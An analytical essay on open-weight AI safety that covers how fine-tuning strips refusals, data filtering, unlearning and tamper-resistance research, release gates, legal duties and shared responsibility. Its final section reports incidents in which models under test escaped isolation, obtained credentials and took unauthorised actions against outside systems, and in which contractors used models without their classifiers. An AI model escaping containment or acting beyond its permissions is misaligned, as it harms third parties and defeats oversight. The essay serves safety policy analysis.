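Most safeguards can't survive once a model's weights are published. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and can usually train away its refusals. Of the measures meant to last, removing dangerous material from the training data has held up best. In a 2025 study, it withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, while outside testers have broken other methods within several hundred steps. But a user can still give the model the information that was missing from its training.

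### What disappears with the download

Someone running their own copy of a model can leave out the classifiers, and the developer has no account to ban. The model's trained tendency to refuse is part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

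*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including some that other researchers had hardened. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model complied. Tampered models also had to keep at least 90% of their score on a general knowledge test, since a model that has lost its abilities is little use to an attacker. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. These models had 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer, but in a smaller trial a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93.

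Even fine-tuning on harmless data made the models in these tests more willing to answer harmful requests, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork could weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

Once a model's weights are published, the developer can't remotely repair its safeguards in the copies people have downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People were soon downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

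Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish the result for ordinary users, who then need no such skill themselves. As a hypothetical example, if removing a safeguard cost $1 million and 10,000 people downloaded the altered version, that would be $100 per person. A safeguard that is expensive to remove may therefore stop a lone attacker, but it protects much less once somebody has shared a copy without it.

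Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that fine-tuning as burdensome as possible. Researchers usually measure the burden in steps, each a single adjustment of the weights, or in tokens, the words and word fragments that the model trains on.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

An attacker has to teach a model any subject it never learned, which takes more work than disabling its refusals.

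In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They listed terms common in text about biological threats and flagged every training document containing at least two. In one version, they dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. In another, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

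The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biological threats, but about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

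These are good results, but the attack still cost only about $170, assuming $5 per chip-hour for about 17 hours on two high-end chips. An attacker would also need suitable text to train on, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. The questions tested factual knowledge related to biological threats, which is easier to measure than the ability to carry out a biological attack.

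#### Supplying the knowledge again

A user can get around the filtering by pasting the missing information into a prompt or giving the model a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary.

They then added circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. This stopped the models from using the supplied summaries, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

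O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could also find any information a model can find by searching, so the model adds less. That is fair for a single fact, but a capable model might also explain the material and combine it with other sources. Filtering could still make this harder. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same of models, though they know of no direct test on large ones.

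#### Which subjects can developers filter?

Filtering training data seems to suit biology better than cybersecurity. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the US open-weight model developer Thinking Machines, observes that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings and protocols that a model learns from particular documents. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders rely on much of the same knowledge, so a model that knew too little about software flaws to help an attacker would also be a poor assistant to a defender. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

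How much data the filtering removes also matters. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the halving. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because a model can learn a lot from the half that remains.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes individual words and passages from training data instead of whole documents. It also suggests that the developer of a closed model could offer the public a filtered version and give trusted users the unfiltered one. An open-weight developer could publish the filtered version and keep the unfiltered one on its own servers.

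#### Suppressing a subject during training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Ordinary training steps adjust a model's weights so that it predicts text better. After every 50 of these, they added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the documents they had filtered out.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one.

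| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering alone | Token-level filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression made the attacker do about 20 times as much work as document filtering alone. However, 2 million tokens is only about the length of 15 to 20 novels. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest models, suppression lost its advantage over token-level filtering on medical questions. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, an ability the researchers had wanted to preserve.

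Nobody has shown how these methods work in the largest open-weight models, and the evidence from smaller ones is mixed. In the table, suppression gets stronger with model size, but document filtering alone doesn't. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that in models trained on proteins instead of text, restoring the ability lost through filtering took more resources as the models grew. But Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes how dangerous knowledge can persist in biological models after filtering and how fine-tuning can recover it.

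### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is for the developer to simulate hostile fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights so that such fine-tuning has less effect. This would be very useful if it worked, because a developer could apply it to a finished model without repeating the most expensive part of training.

So far, safeguards mostly haven't survived once a model's weights are published. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report that their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best result confirmed by other researchers was several hundred training steps. One reason for the gap is that a safeguard may work only against the attacks its inventors trained it on, but a real attacker can try different settings until something works.

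Hossain and colleagues imitated this by running 40 trials for each attack, and none of the defences they tested withstood the attacks at full strength. The most successful, TAR, lowered one model's worst score by 0.12. But few people would choose to use the protected model. It scored 18% on a general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original, partly because it had become worse at following the required answer format.

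Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. One defence, Booster, cut a model's score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could protect a business that accidentally includes a few harmful examples in its fine-tuning data. It wouldn't stop a determined attacker, who can train for longer.

### Unlearning

RMU, a common unlearning method, trains a finished model so that its internal representation of a dangerous topic becomes meaningless, while its representations of other topics stay the same. Circuit breaking works similarly.

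Tse and colleagues cite evidence that these methods hide knowledge instead of removing it. Researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the hidden topic. Those examples couldn't have restored the knowledge if it had been removed.

Other experiments support this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. Glarou and Jaggi found that adding RMU to a filtered model increased the attacker's work by less than half. Even perfect unlearning would not stop a capable model from using information supplied in its prompt.

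A more promising idea is to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate module during training, as in Wybitul's scheme, and leave that module out of the published weights. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

### The UK institute's ratings

In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rated the available measures. The ratings are the "best guesses" of technical researchers on the institute's safeguards team. The table gives their main judgements.

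| Measure | The researchers' judgement |
|---|---|
| Filtering training data | One of the two most important measures, though hard to do well on data from the whole web |
| Audits with full access to the weights | The other most important measure, because they show what a modified model could do |
| Training to resist tampering | Attackers can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples |
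| Filters supplied alongside the model | Trivial to disable, but useful against accidents and unskilled misuse |
| Marks that help trace copies of a model | Possible to evade with some effort, but useful for investigations |
| Withdrawing the download | Can't recall existing copies, but can slow the spread |
| Not publishing the weights | A strong defence against many of the risks |

The institute helped carry out the *Deep Ignorance* study, so its high opinion of filtering rests partly on its own work. The later tests by Hossain and colleagues do support its low opinion of tamper-resistant training.

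### Testing a tampered copy before release

A developer can learn what an attacker might do with a model by attacking it first. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before publishing the weights in August 2025. The model is now far behind the frontier, but the test is still the most detailed public example. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

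In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who has strong technical skills, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without damaging its other abilities. It then trained copies to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser, and at hacking exercises. It compared these copies with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model crosses that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

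The tampered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It also scored below o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model didn't reach "High" in either field. METR (2025) reviewed the method but not whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

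OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that were already available and found that it added little. OpenAI had tampered with gpt-oss but not with the other models, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. Erring in that direction is reasonable because a release can't be undone.

The newest comparable test is from Thinking Machines, which described it in July 2026 after publishing two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and cyber tasks. The altered versions gave no more dangerous help than existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded that refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard". The company doesn't mention giving the models extra training in biology and hacking, as OpenAI did, so its test may be weaker evidence of what a well-funded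 attacker could achieve.

#### Why a test of the original isn't enough

On one biology test, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After tampering, the same model scored higher than human experts, so testing only the released version would have missed its ability.

Altered versions can also gain abilities the original lacked. Users may train a model on specialist data, connect it to a browser or merge it with another model. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to retest whenever the training data, the tools or the form of release changes substantially. But outsiders make most of the changes to an open-weight model, and the developer may never learn of those changes.

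A developer also cannot rely on results from a similar model. Hossain and colleagues found that after tampering, the chat versions of Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than the base versions, but the reverse was true for Llama 3.

### What a decision gate would have to establish

A release gate for open weights has to replace every later check, because nobody can tighten it after the release. The assessment should therefore cover the most dangerous version of the model that someone could plausibly make. Tse and colleagues would allow a full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned copies. They would also set the danger thresholds lower than for a closed model with the same abilities.

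The developer first has to say who the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says developers often leave this vague and proposes specifying the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Without these details, a reviewer can't tell whether a result is reassuring because the model is safe or because the imagined attacker was weak.

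Developers also have to plan for attackers stronger than today's, because the weights will still be in use years later. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that AI agents are reducing the need for expertise, since an agent can do the engineering for someone who couldn't. If so, the main remaining barrier is cost, and developers should estimate what an attack would cost once computing is cheaper and the methods are better known.

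A reviewer should credit a safeguard only to the extent that outsiders have tried and failed to remove it. On current evidence, a reviewer could give some credit to thorough data filtering in biology, and almost none to refusals, unlearning or filters supplied with the download. Testers should also give the tampered model search tools and relevant documents, since a real attacker would do the same.

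The capability gain matters because withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally dangerous one. This argument holds for a single release but can fail over a series. If ten releases in a row were each 10% more capable than the last, the final model would be about 2.6 times as capable as the one before the series began (1.1^10), although no single release had added much. The gate therefore also needs a fixed limit that doesn't move when competitors publish something stronger.

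Developers are beginning to treat publishing a model's weights as a separate decision. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy under which approval to offer a model online no longer counts as approval to publish its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will compare each candidate with the strongest open-weight model and leading closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety.

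A fair standard for publishing weights is that the most dangerous version a well-funded attacker could make should stay below the fixed limit, with a margin for better methods later. This is fairer than requiring certainty, which would block every release and deny the public the benefits of open models, because no test can prove that nobody will ever find a better attack. If the evidence doesn't meet the standard, the developer can still let people fine-tune the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off access. It can reconsider publishing once defenders have had time to prepare.

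## Who keeps the gate for an open-weight model after release?

Once a model's weights are public, no single party controls all access to it. Several parties share the remaining control: the site that distributes the weights, the people who alter them, the companies that host the model and the businesses that build on it. Each can refuse to help an attacker, but none can stop someone who already has a copy from running it on their own computer.

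### From the developer to the user

The table shows what each party can do about an open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025.

| Party | What it can see | What it can block or repair |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests, its own services and whatever becomes public | Can withhold the weights; after release, can only offer a new version |
| Repository | Who uploads files, and who asks for gated ones | Can remove files, suspend accounts and restrict downloads |
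| Person who alters the model | Their own copy | Can add or remove safeguards in that copy |
| Inference provider | Its customers' accounts and requests | Can filter requests, ban customers and replace the model on its own service |
| Application builder | What people do in its app | Can limit the data and tools the model reaches |
| User | Their own use | Can choose not to misuse it |

OpenAI had the most control before releasing the model's weights, when Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous a tampered copy could become. It can't observe the copies that others run, but it can look for indirect evidence of misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study abuse of similar closed models, examine altered copies that people post publicly, and exchange warnings with other companies. Developers can discover new kinds of misuse this way but can rarely identify who is responsible.

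A developer can also supply safeguards for others to install. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks content against a written policy. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), the company added ready-made policies for apps that teenagers use. A small business can choose to use these policies instead of writing its own.

Licence terms are weaker still. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Someone can also alter a model and upload the new version without the original restrictions.

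### What repositories do

Hugging Face, the main repository for open-weight models, lets developers require people to log in, share their contact details and wait for approval before downloading a model. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b without such a gate.

Hugging Face also has rules about what people upload, which ConductAtlas summarises in *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Before uploading anything that could help generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror content, users must take steps to reduce that risk. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions.

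Hugging Face has enforced its rules poorly in at least one area. In the summer of 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* examined image-editing Spaces, which are small apps that people publish on Hugging Face. Hugging Face bans non-consensual intimate imagery, but only 3% of the audited Spaces showed any sign of checking their output. Of the monitored requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were for undressing or otherwise sexualising a person.

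The full report, by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), left out private and gated Spaces and relied partly on a language model to judge the results, so these figures don't describe the whole site. They are still damaging, because a repository's operator has more control over an app than over a downloaded model. When a Space runs on Hugging Face's machines, the company could screen requests and answers as any inference provider can.

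A simple search would have caught some violations. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face hosted dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, many with explicit file names.

Removing a model from one repository may only move it to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that depict real people under pressure from payment companies. Its users worked together to save them, uploading more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Removal works better when repositories share lists of banned files, though a small change to a file can prevent an exact match.

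Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI to scan model files for hidden backdoors and code that could harm whoever runs them. Protect AI's scanner has found vulnerabilities in thousands of open models, but it doesn't test whether a model would help its user attack someone else.

### Altered copies

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reports that public repositories host millions of models, many of them altered versions of a fairly small number of originals. Most alterations are useful, such as compressing a model to fit on a laptop or training it on a language that its developer neglected.

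One person can remove the refusals from OpenAI's gpt-oss, a second can merge the result with another model, and a third can connect the merged model to the internet. None of them has to repeat OpenAI's tests, and each new upload makes it harder to work out who changed what.

Methods for tracing copies are imperfect, but a repository could use them to label altered models. The label would at least warn a hospital that the copy it is about to install isn't the one OpenAI tested.

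### Hosts and application builders

An inference provider that serves an open model can operate almost the same access gate as the developer of a closed model. It knows the customer's account, sees the requests, and can install a repaired version for all its customers at once.

Many providers can offer the same open-weight model. If ten companies host gpt-oss-120b and nine filter requests for malware, someone who wants malware can use the tenth. A provider that adds strict filters may also lose honest customers to one that doesn't. Voluntary filtering is therefore unlikely to last, which is a good argument for giving every provider the same minimum duties.

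Application builders have a different kind of control because they decide what the model can access. Suppose the woman who maintains the shop's website adds an assistant built on gpt-oss to answer questions about deliveries. If the assistant can't open the customer records, a thief who jailbreaks it won't get them. Giving it access would leave the shop dependent on the model's refusals, which are much less reliable than blocking access to the database.

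Repairs are difficult to coordinate along this chain. If a researcher finds a serious flaw in gpt-oss, OpenAI can publish a new version, but it doesn't know everyone who needs it. In August 2026, an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a confidential channel for reporting security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The group would analyse the reports and notify those affected. Hugging Face helped draft the proposal, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hadn't joined the group, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). A channel like this needs developers to take part, because they know the most about how their models fail.

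### What the law requires

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the technical paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not it publishes the weights.

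Some of these duties fit open models poorly. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and a developer can't report incidents it never hears about. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice acknowledges that monitoring is difficult after release and encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to those who build on the model.

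By this measure, gpt-oss-120b probably isn't a systemic-risk model. OpenAI's model card puts its training at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At about 10^15 operations per second, close to the chip's top speed for standard 16-bit training, that comes to

2.1 million × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 operations

The true figure is probably lower, since chips rarely run at full speed. The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its abilities.

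#### When does someone who alters a model become responsible for it?

Under EU rules, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change generally qualifies under the Commission's 2025 guidelines if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

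The rule of thumb applies only to modifiers who use at least about a third as much computing as the original training. If that training took $30 million of computing, a modifier would have to spend about $10 million. This threshold protects ordinary users, such as a hospital that trains a model on its own paperwork, but it also misses most people who strip out safeguards, because they need so little computing power. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200.

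For the most capable models, a better test would be the effect of the change. Someone who deliberately removes a dangerous model's safeguards and publishes the result has made an important release decision, even if the work took only an afternoon.

#### Repositories and hosts

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, and a company that only stores or runs someone else's unmodified model generally isn't a provider. But under the EU's Digital Services Act, repositories must let people report illegal content, and they can lose their protection from liability if they know about it and leave it up. These rules are easier to apply to an illegal image than to a set of weights, which may be legal to own and have both good and bad uses.

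#### The United States and China

The California, New York and Illinois laws don't exempt open-weight models. They would apply to a large company such as Meta if it published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training gpt-oss-120b took far fewer operations than that. The laws also don't apply to companies that only host models or make small changes to them.

The federal government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. If so, the government has its priorities backwards, because open models are the ones it can't ask a developer to fix after launch.

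China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but they mostly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. A Chinese standards committee has separately urged developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell people what security responsibilities come with downloading a model.

### Who would the proposals make responsible?

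The idea of dividing the work dates back to at least July 2024, when the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, listed developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and application builders as separate parties with different powers to reduce risk. The same year, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government learn to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

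More recent proposals divide the responsibility in different ways.

| Proposal | Who decides on release | Who acts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | The developer, using three risk zones | Mainly repositories and companies that deploy the model |
| *Beyond the Binary* | The developer, under standards that AI safety institutes help write | Whoever manages access for vetted researchers |
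| Toh and Jain | A regulator or independent body assigns each system to a tier | The operator of each controlled service |
| OpenAI | The developer, after government testing and independent assessment | Inference providers, application companies and users, each for the systems they control |

Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, a developer can release a green-zone model to everyone. A yellow-zone model should have a staged or restricted release, with protective measures by both the developer and the hosting platforms. A red-zone model should not be released. The scheme is practical for a developer that wants to behave well, but the developer classifies its own model, and nothing in the framework compels a repository to help. The framework also does not settle who should be responsible for harm after someone modifies a model.

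*Beyond the Binary* proposes releasing some powerful models to credentialed researchers but not for public download. It compares this with UK Biobank, which gives approved scientists access to health data under security rules. It also suggests sandboxes, where researchers can experiment with a model without handling the raw weights.

Sandboxes look safer than vetted downloads for dangerous models, because a single leak of the weights ends the restriction for everyone. If 500 approved researchers each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 39% (1 − 0.999^500). Vetted downloads therefore make most sense for small groups, or for models whose public release would be bad but not disastrous.

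Toh and Jain would move the decision about releasing weights from developers to a regulating body. Their first tier covers modest models for learning, with open weights. The second covers research and business use, with identity checks that become stricter as models become more capable. The third covers frontier systems, whose weights nobody may publish. The regulating body would score each system on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record, then place it in the highest tier that any score indicates.

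An outside body has less reason than a developer to underrate a risk. But a model's autonomy depends heavily on what an application builder does with it after release. A model that only answers questions could be placed in the second tier and released with open weights, and a customer could turn it into an agent that works for days without supervision. The regulator could move the new agent to the third tier, but it couldn't take back the weights. The rule against publishing third-tier weights can also be too strict. A modest model built to help run a power grid could end up in that tier, although a grid operator might be safer with a copy that runs offline.

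OpenAI wants governments to place security duties on every company in the chain. This proposal does more than the other three to address hosts that compete by filtering less. It also suits OpenAI commercially, since many of those hosts sell cheaper alternatives to its closed models. The duties should therefore be simple ones that a small host can meet, such as keeping accounts secure, responding to abuse reports and cutting off customers who repeatedly seek help with serious crimes.

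### Should responsibility follow control?

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) argues that the people who controlled a choice should answer for its results. Buytaert founded Drupal, open-source software for building websites, and uses it as an example. The owner of a fraudulent site that runs on Drupal is to blame for the fraud. The Drupal project is responsible for what it controls, such as handling reports of security flaws and publishing fixes.

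The principle puts duties on the people who can prevent harm. An inference provider that ignores months of obvious abuse can't blame OpenAI for publishing the weights, nor can a company blame the model after letting an assistant delete records without approval.

It is hard to assign duties to a developer that gave up control by choice. Suppose two companies build equally dangerous models. One keeps its model closed and has to monitor users, ban attackers and repair jailbreaks. The other publishes the weights and can do none of this. If duties depended only on present control, the second company would have fewer because it had made itself unable to help.

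Buytaert partly avoids this by counting the release as a choice the developer controls, and accepts that the release could be "the last moment anyone had meaningful control". The developer should then answer for what it could reasonably foresee at release. OpenAI knew that people could remove gpt-oss's refusals, because its own staff had done it. It would be less fair to blame OpenAI for an ability that someone added years later with secret data.

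A developer also keeps some duties after it loses control of a model. It can still accept reports, warn the hosts it knows about and publish better filters. The Drupal project can't force site owners to install updates either, but it still writes them and tells owners to upgrade.

A second weakness is that the person with control may be impossible to find. If an anonymous uploader strips a model's safeguards and a thief uses the model to rob the shop, both are responsible, but the shop may never recover its money from either. Making the developer pay for every such crime would help victims, but universities and small firms might stop publishing models because they couldn't afford the risk. A reasonable compromise is to hold developers liable only if they skipped sensible tests or ignored the results.

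### What advocates of open weights reply

The argument became heated in the summer of 2026, after reports that US officials had considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia supported its warning against "premature restrictions", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

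The two sides disagree mostly about which models are dangerous enough to restrict. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which publishes no frontier weights, joined Nvidia in opposing such bans. Anthropic's chief executive called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

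Advocates argue that outside scrutiny makes open models safer because testers can attack a model with the same tools a criminal would use. This is an advantage over a closed model, whose developer decides what testers see, but only if skilled people do the testing.

Privacy is a stronger argument against monitoring private copies. No rule could expose a criminal's use of the model without also exposing a hospital's patient records. Only companies that serve a model to others should therefore have a duty to monitor its use.

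Open weights also make customers less dependent on a few firms. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 in June, its customers lost the model overnight, while a business with its own copy of an open model could have kept using it. Buytaert adds that rules only the largest companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition without necessarily making anyone safer.

Lehane (2026) makes a similar case on behalf of OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He argues that strict safety rules should apply to the few laboratories at the frontier and shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name", since most open models compete on cost, control and speed. That is a good reason to exempt most open models, but not the few near the frontier, and Lehane expects open models to approach today's frontier.

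For those few, Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second is hard for any one country to establish. Chinese laboratories are already the default source of open weights worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, so an American ban might only change which model people download.

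A government that has never tested a model can't show that it is dangerous, and the developer has little reason to volunteer evidence that it is. Developers of models near the frontier should therefore have to test tampered copies and give the results to the government before publishing. The government would then have to justify any decision to block the release.

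## How do gates fail when nobody jailbreaks the model?

Several of the worst gate failures of 2026 involved no jailbreak. In different cases, testers had switched the safeguards off, contractors had obtained a key, or a software setting had disabled a classifier and its logs for eleven months. A gate can also fail because someone copies the model's abilities, or because the developer rewrites the rule that would have closed it. Even a gate without these faults achieves little if an attacker can download an equally capable model that has no gate.

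### Routes the gate doesn't cover

Developers design most safeguards for customers, but researchers and testers use the models too, often with fewer safeguards. A classifier that blocks hacking requests would hide how well a model can hack, so testers turn it off. In 2026, models in tests run by three organisations affected outside systems.

Without being told to, models in OpenAI's internal cyber tests escaped their isolated environment in July and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, but didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

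Later that month, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in about one in five of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

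*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) recounts similar incidents at Anthropic, in which Claude models attacked real websites after a test mistakenly gave them internet access. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, complained in a letter that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months.

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection that was missing | The safeguards on its public products, and monitoring of the models' reasoning | Cyber classifiers, which AISI had turned off on purpose, and live monitoring | A working barrier between the test and the internet |
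| How staff found out | A security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | A security alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began | A review of old tests, begun two days after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Main changes | Stronger isolation, required monitoring of its most capable models, and clearer rules on who can stop a test | Internet access only with a specific reason, live monitoring, and checks that tasks are solvable | A classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person |

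Each organisation was responsible for its own test. An OpenAI team had seen a model reach the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July didn't realise how serious this was. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a wider review found other badly configured test environments, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

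OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous because it describes the system in late August, after staff had studied the incident. OpenAI also found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software made the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

Testers have to turn off some safeguards to learn what a model can do without them. When they remove one, they should add another, such as stronger isolation or a person watching the test live. They should also check that the task is possible. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's models discussed with one another were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible within the rules.

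### Access that is stolen, shared or wrongly granted

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access the same day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access two weeks later. According to The Next Web, Anthropic told reporters it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

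In August, Anthropic disclosed a breach that may be the one Bloomberg reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without its biology classifiers. Nobody took the weights or reached customer data. The timing and the contractors match Bloomberg's story, but the article doesn't connect the two.

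Although the contractors broke the rules and their employers had vetted them, Anthropic was responsible for a system that let a data-labelling account reach one of its most dangerous models. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day, but the path had been open for weeks, and the company found out from an outside tip.

David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. That doesn't follow, because the group had an insider's help and there is no public evidence that a state got in. But a state could recruit a contractor too, so a developer shouldn't assume that a restricted release will keep a model away from states.

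### Abilities that leave by copying

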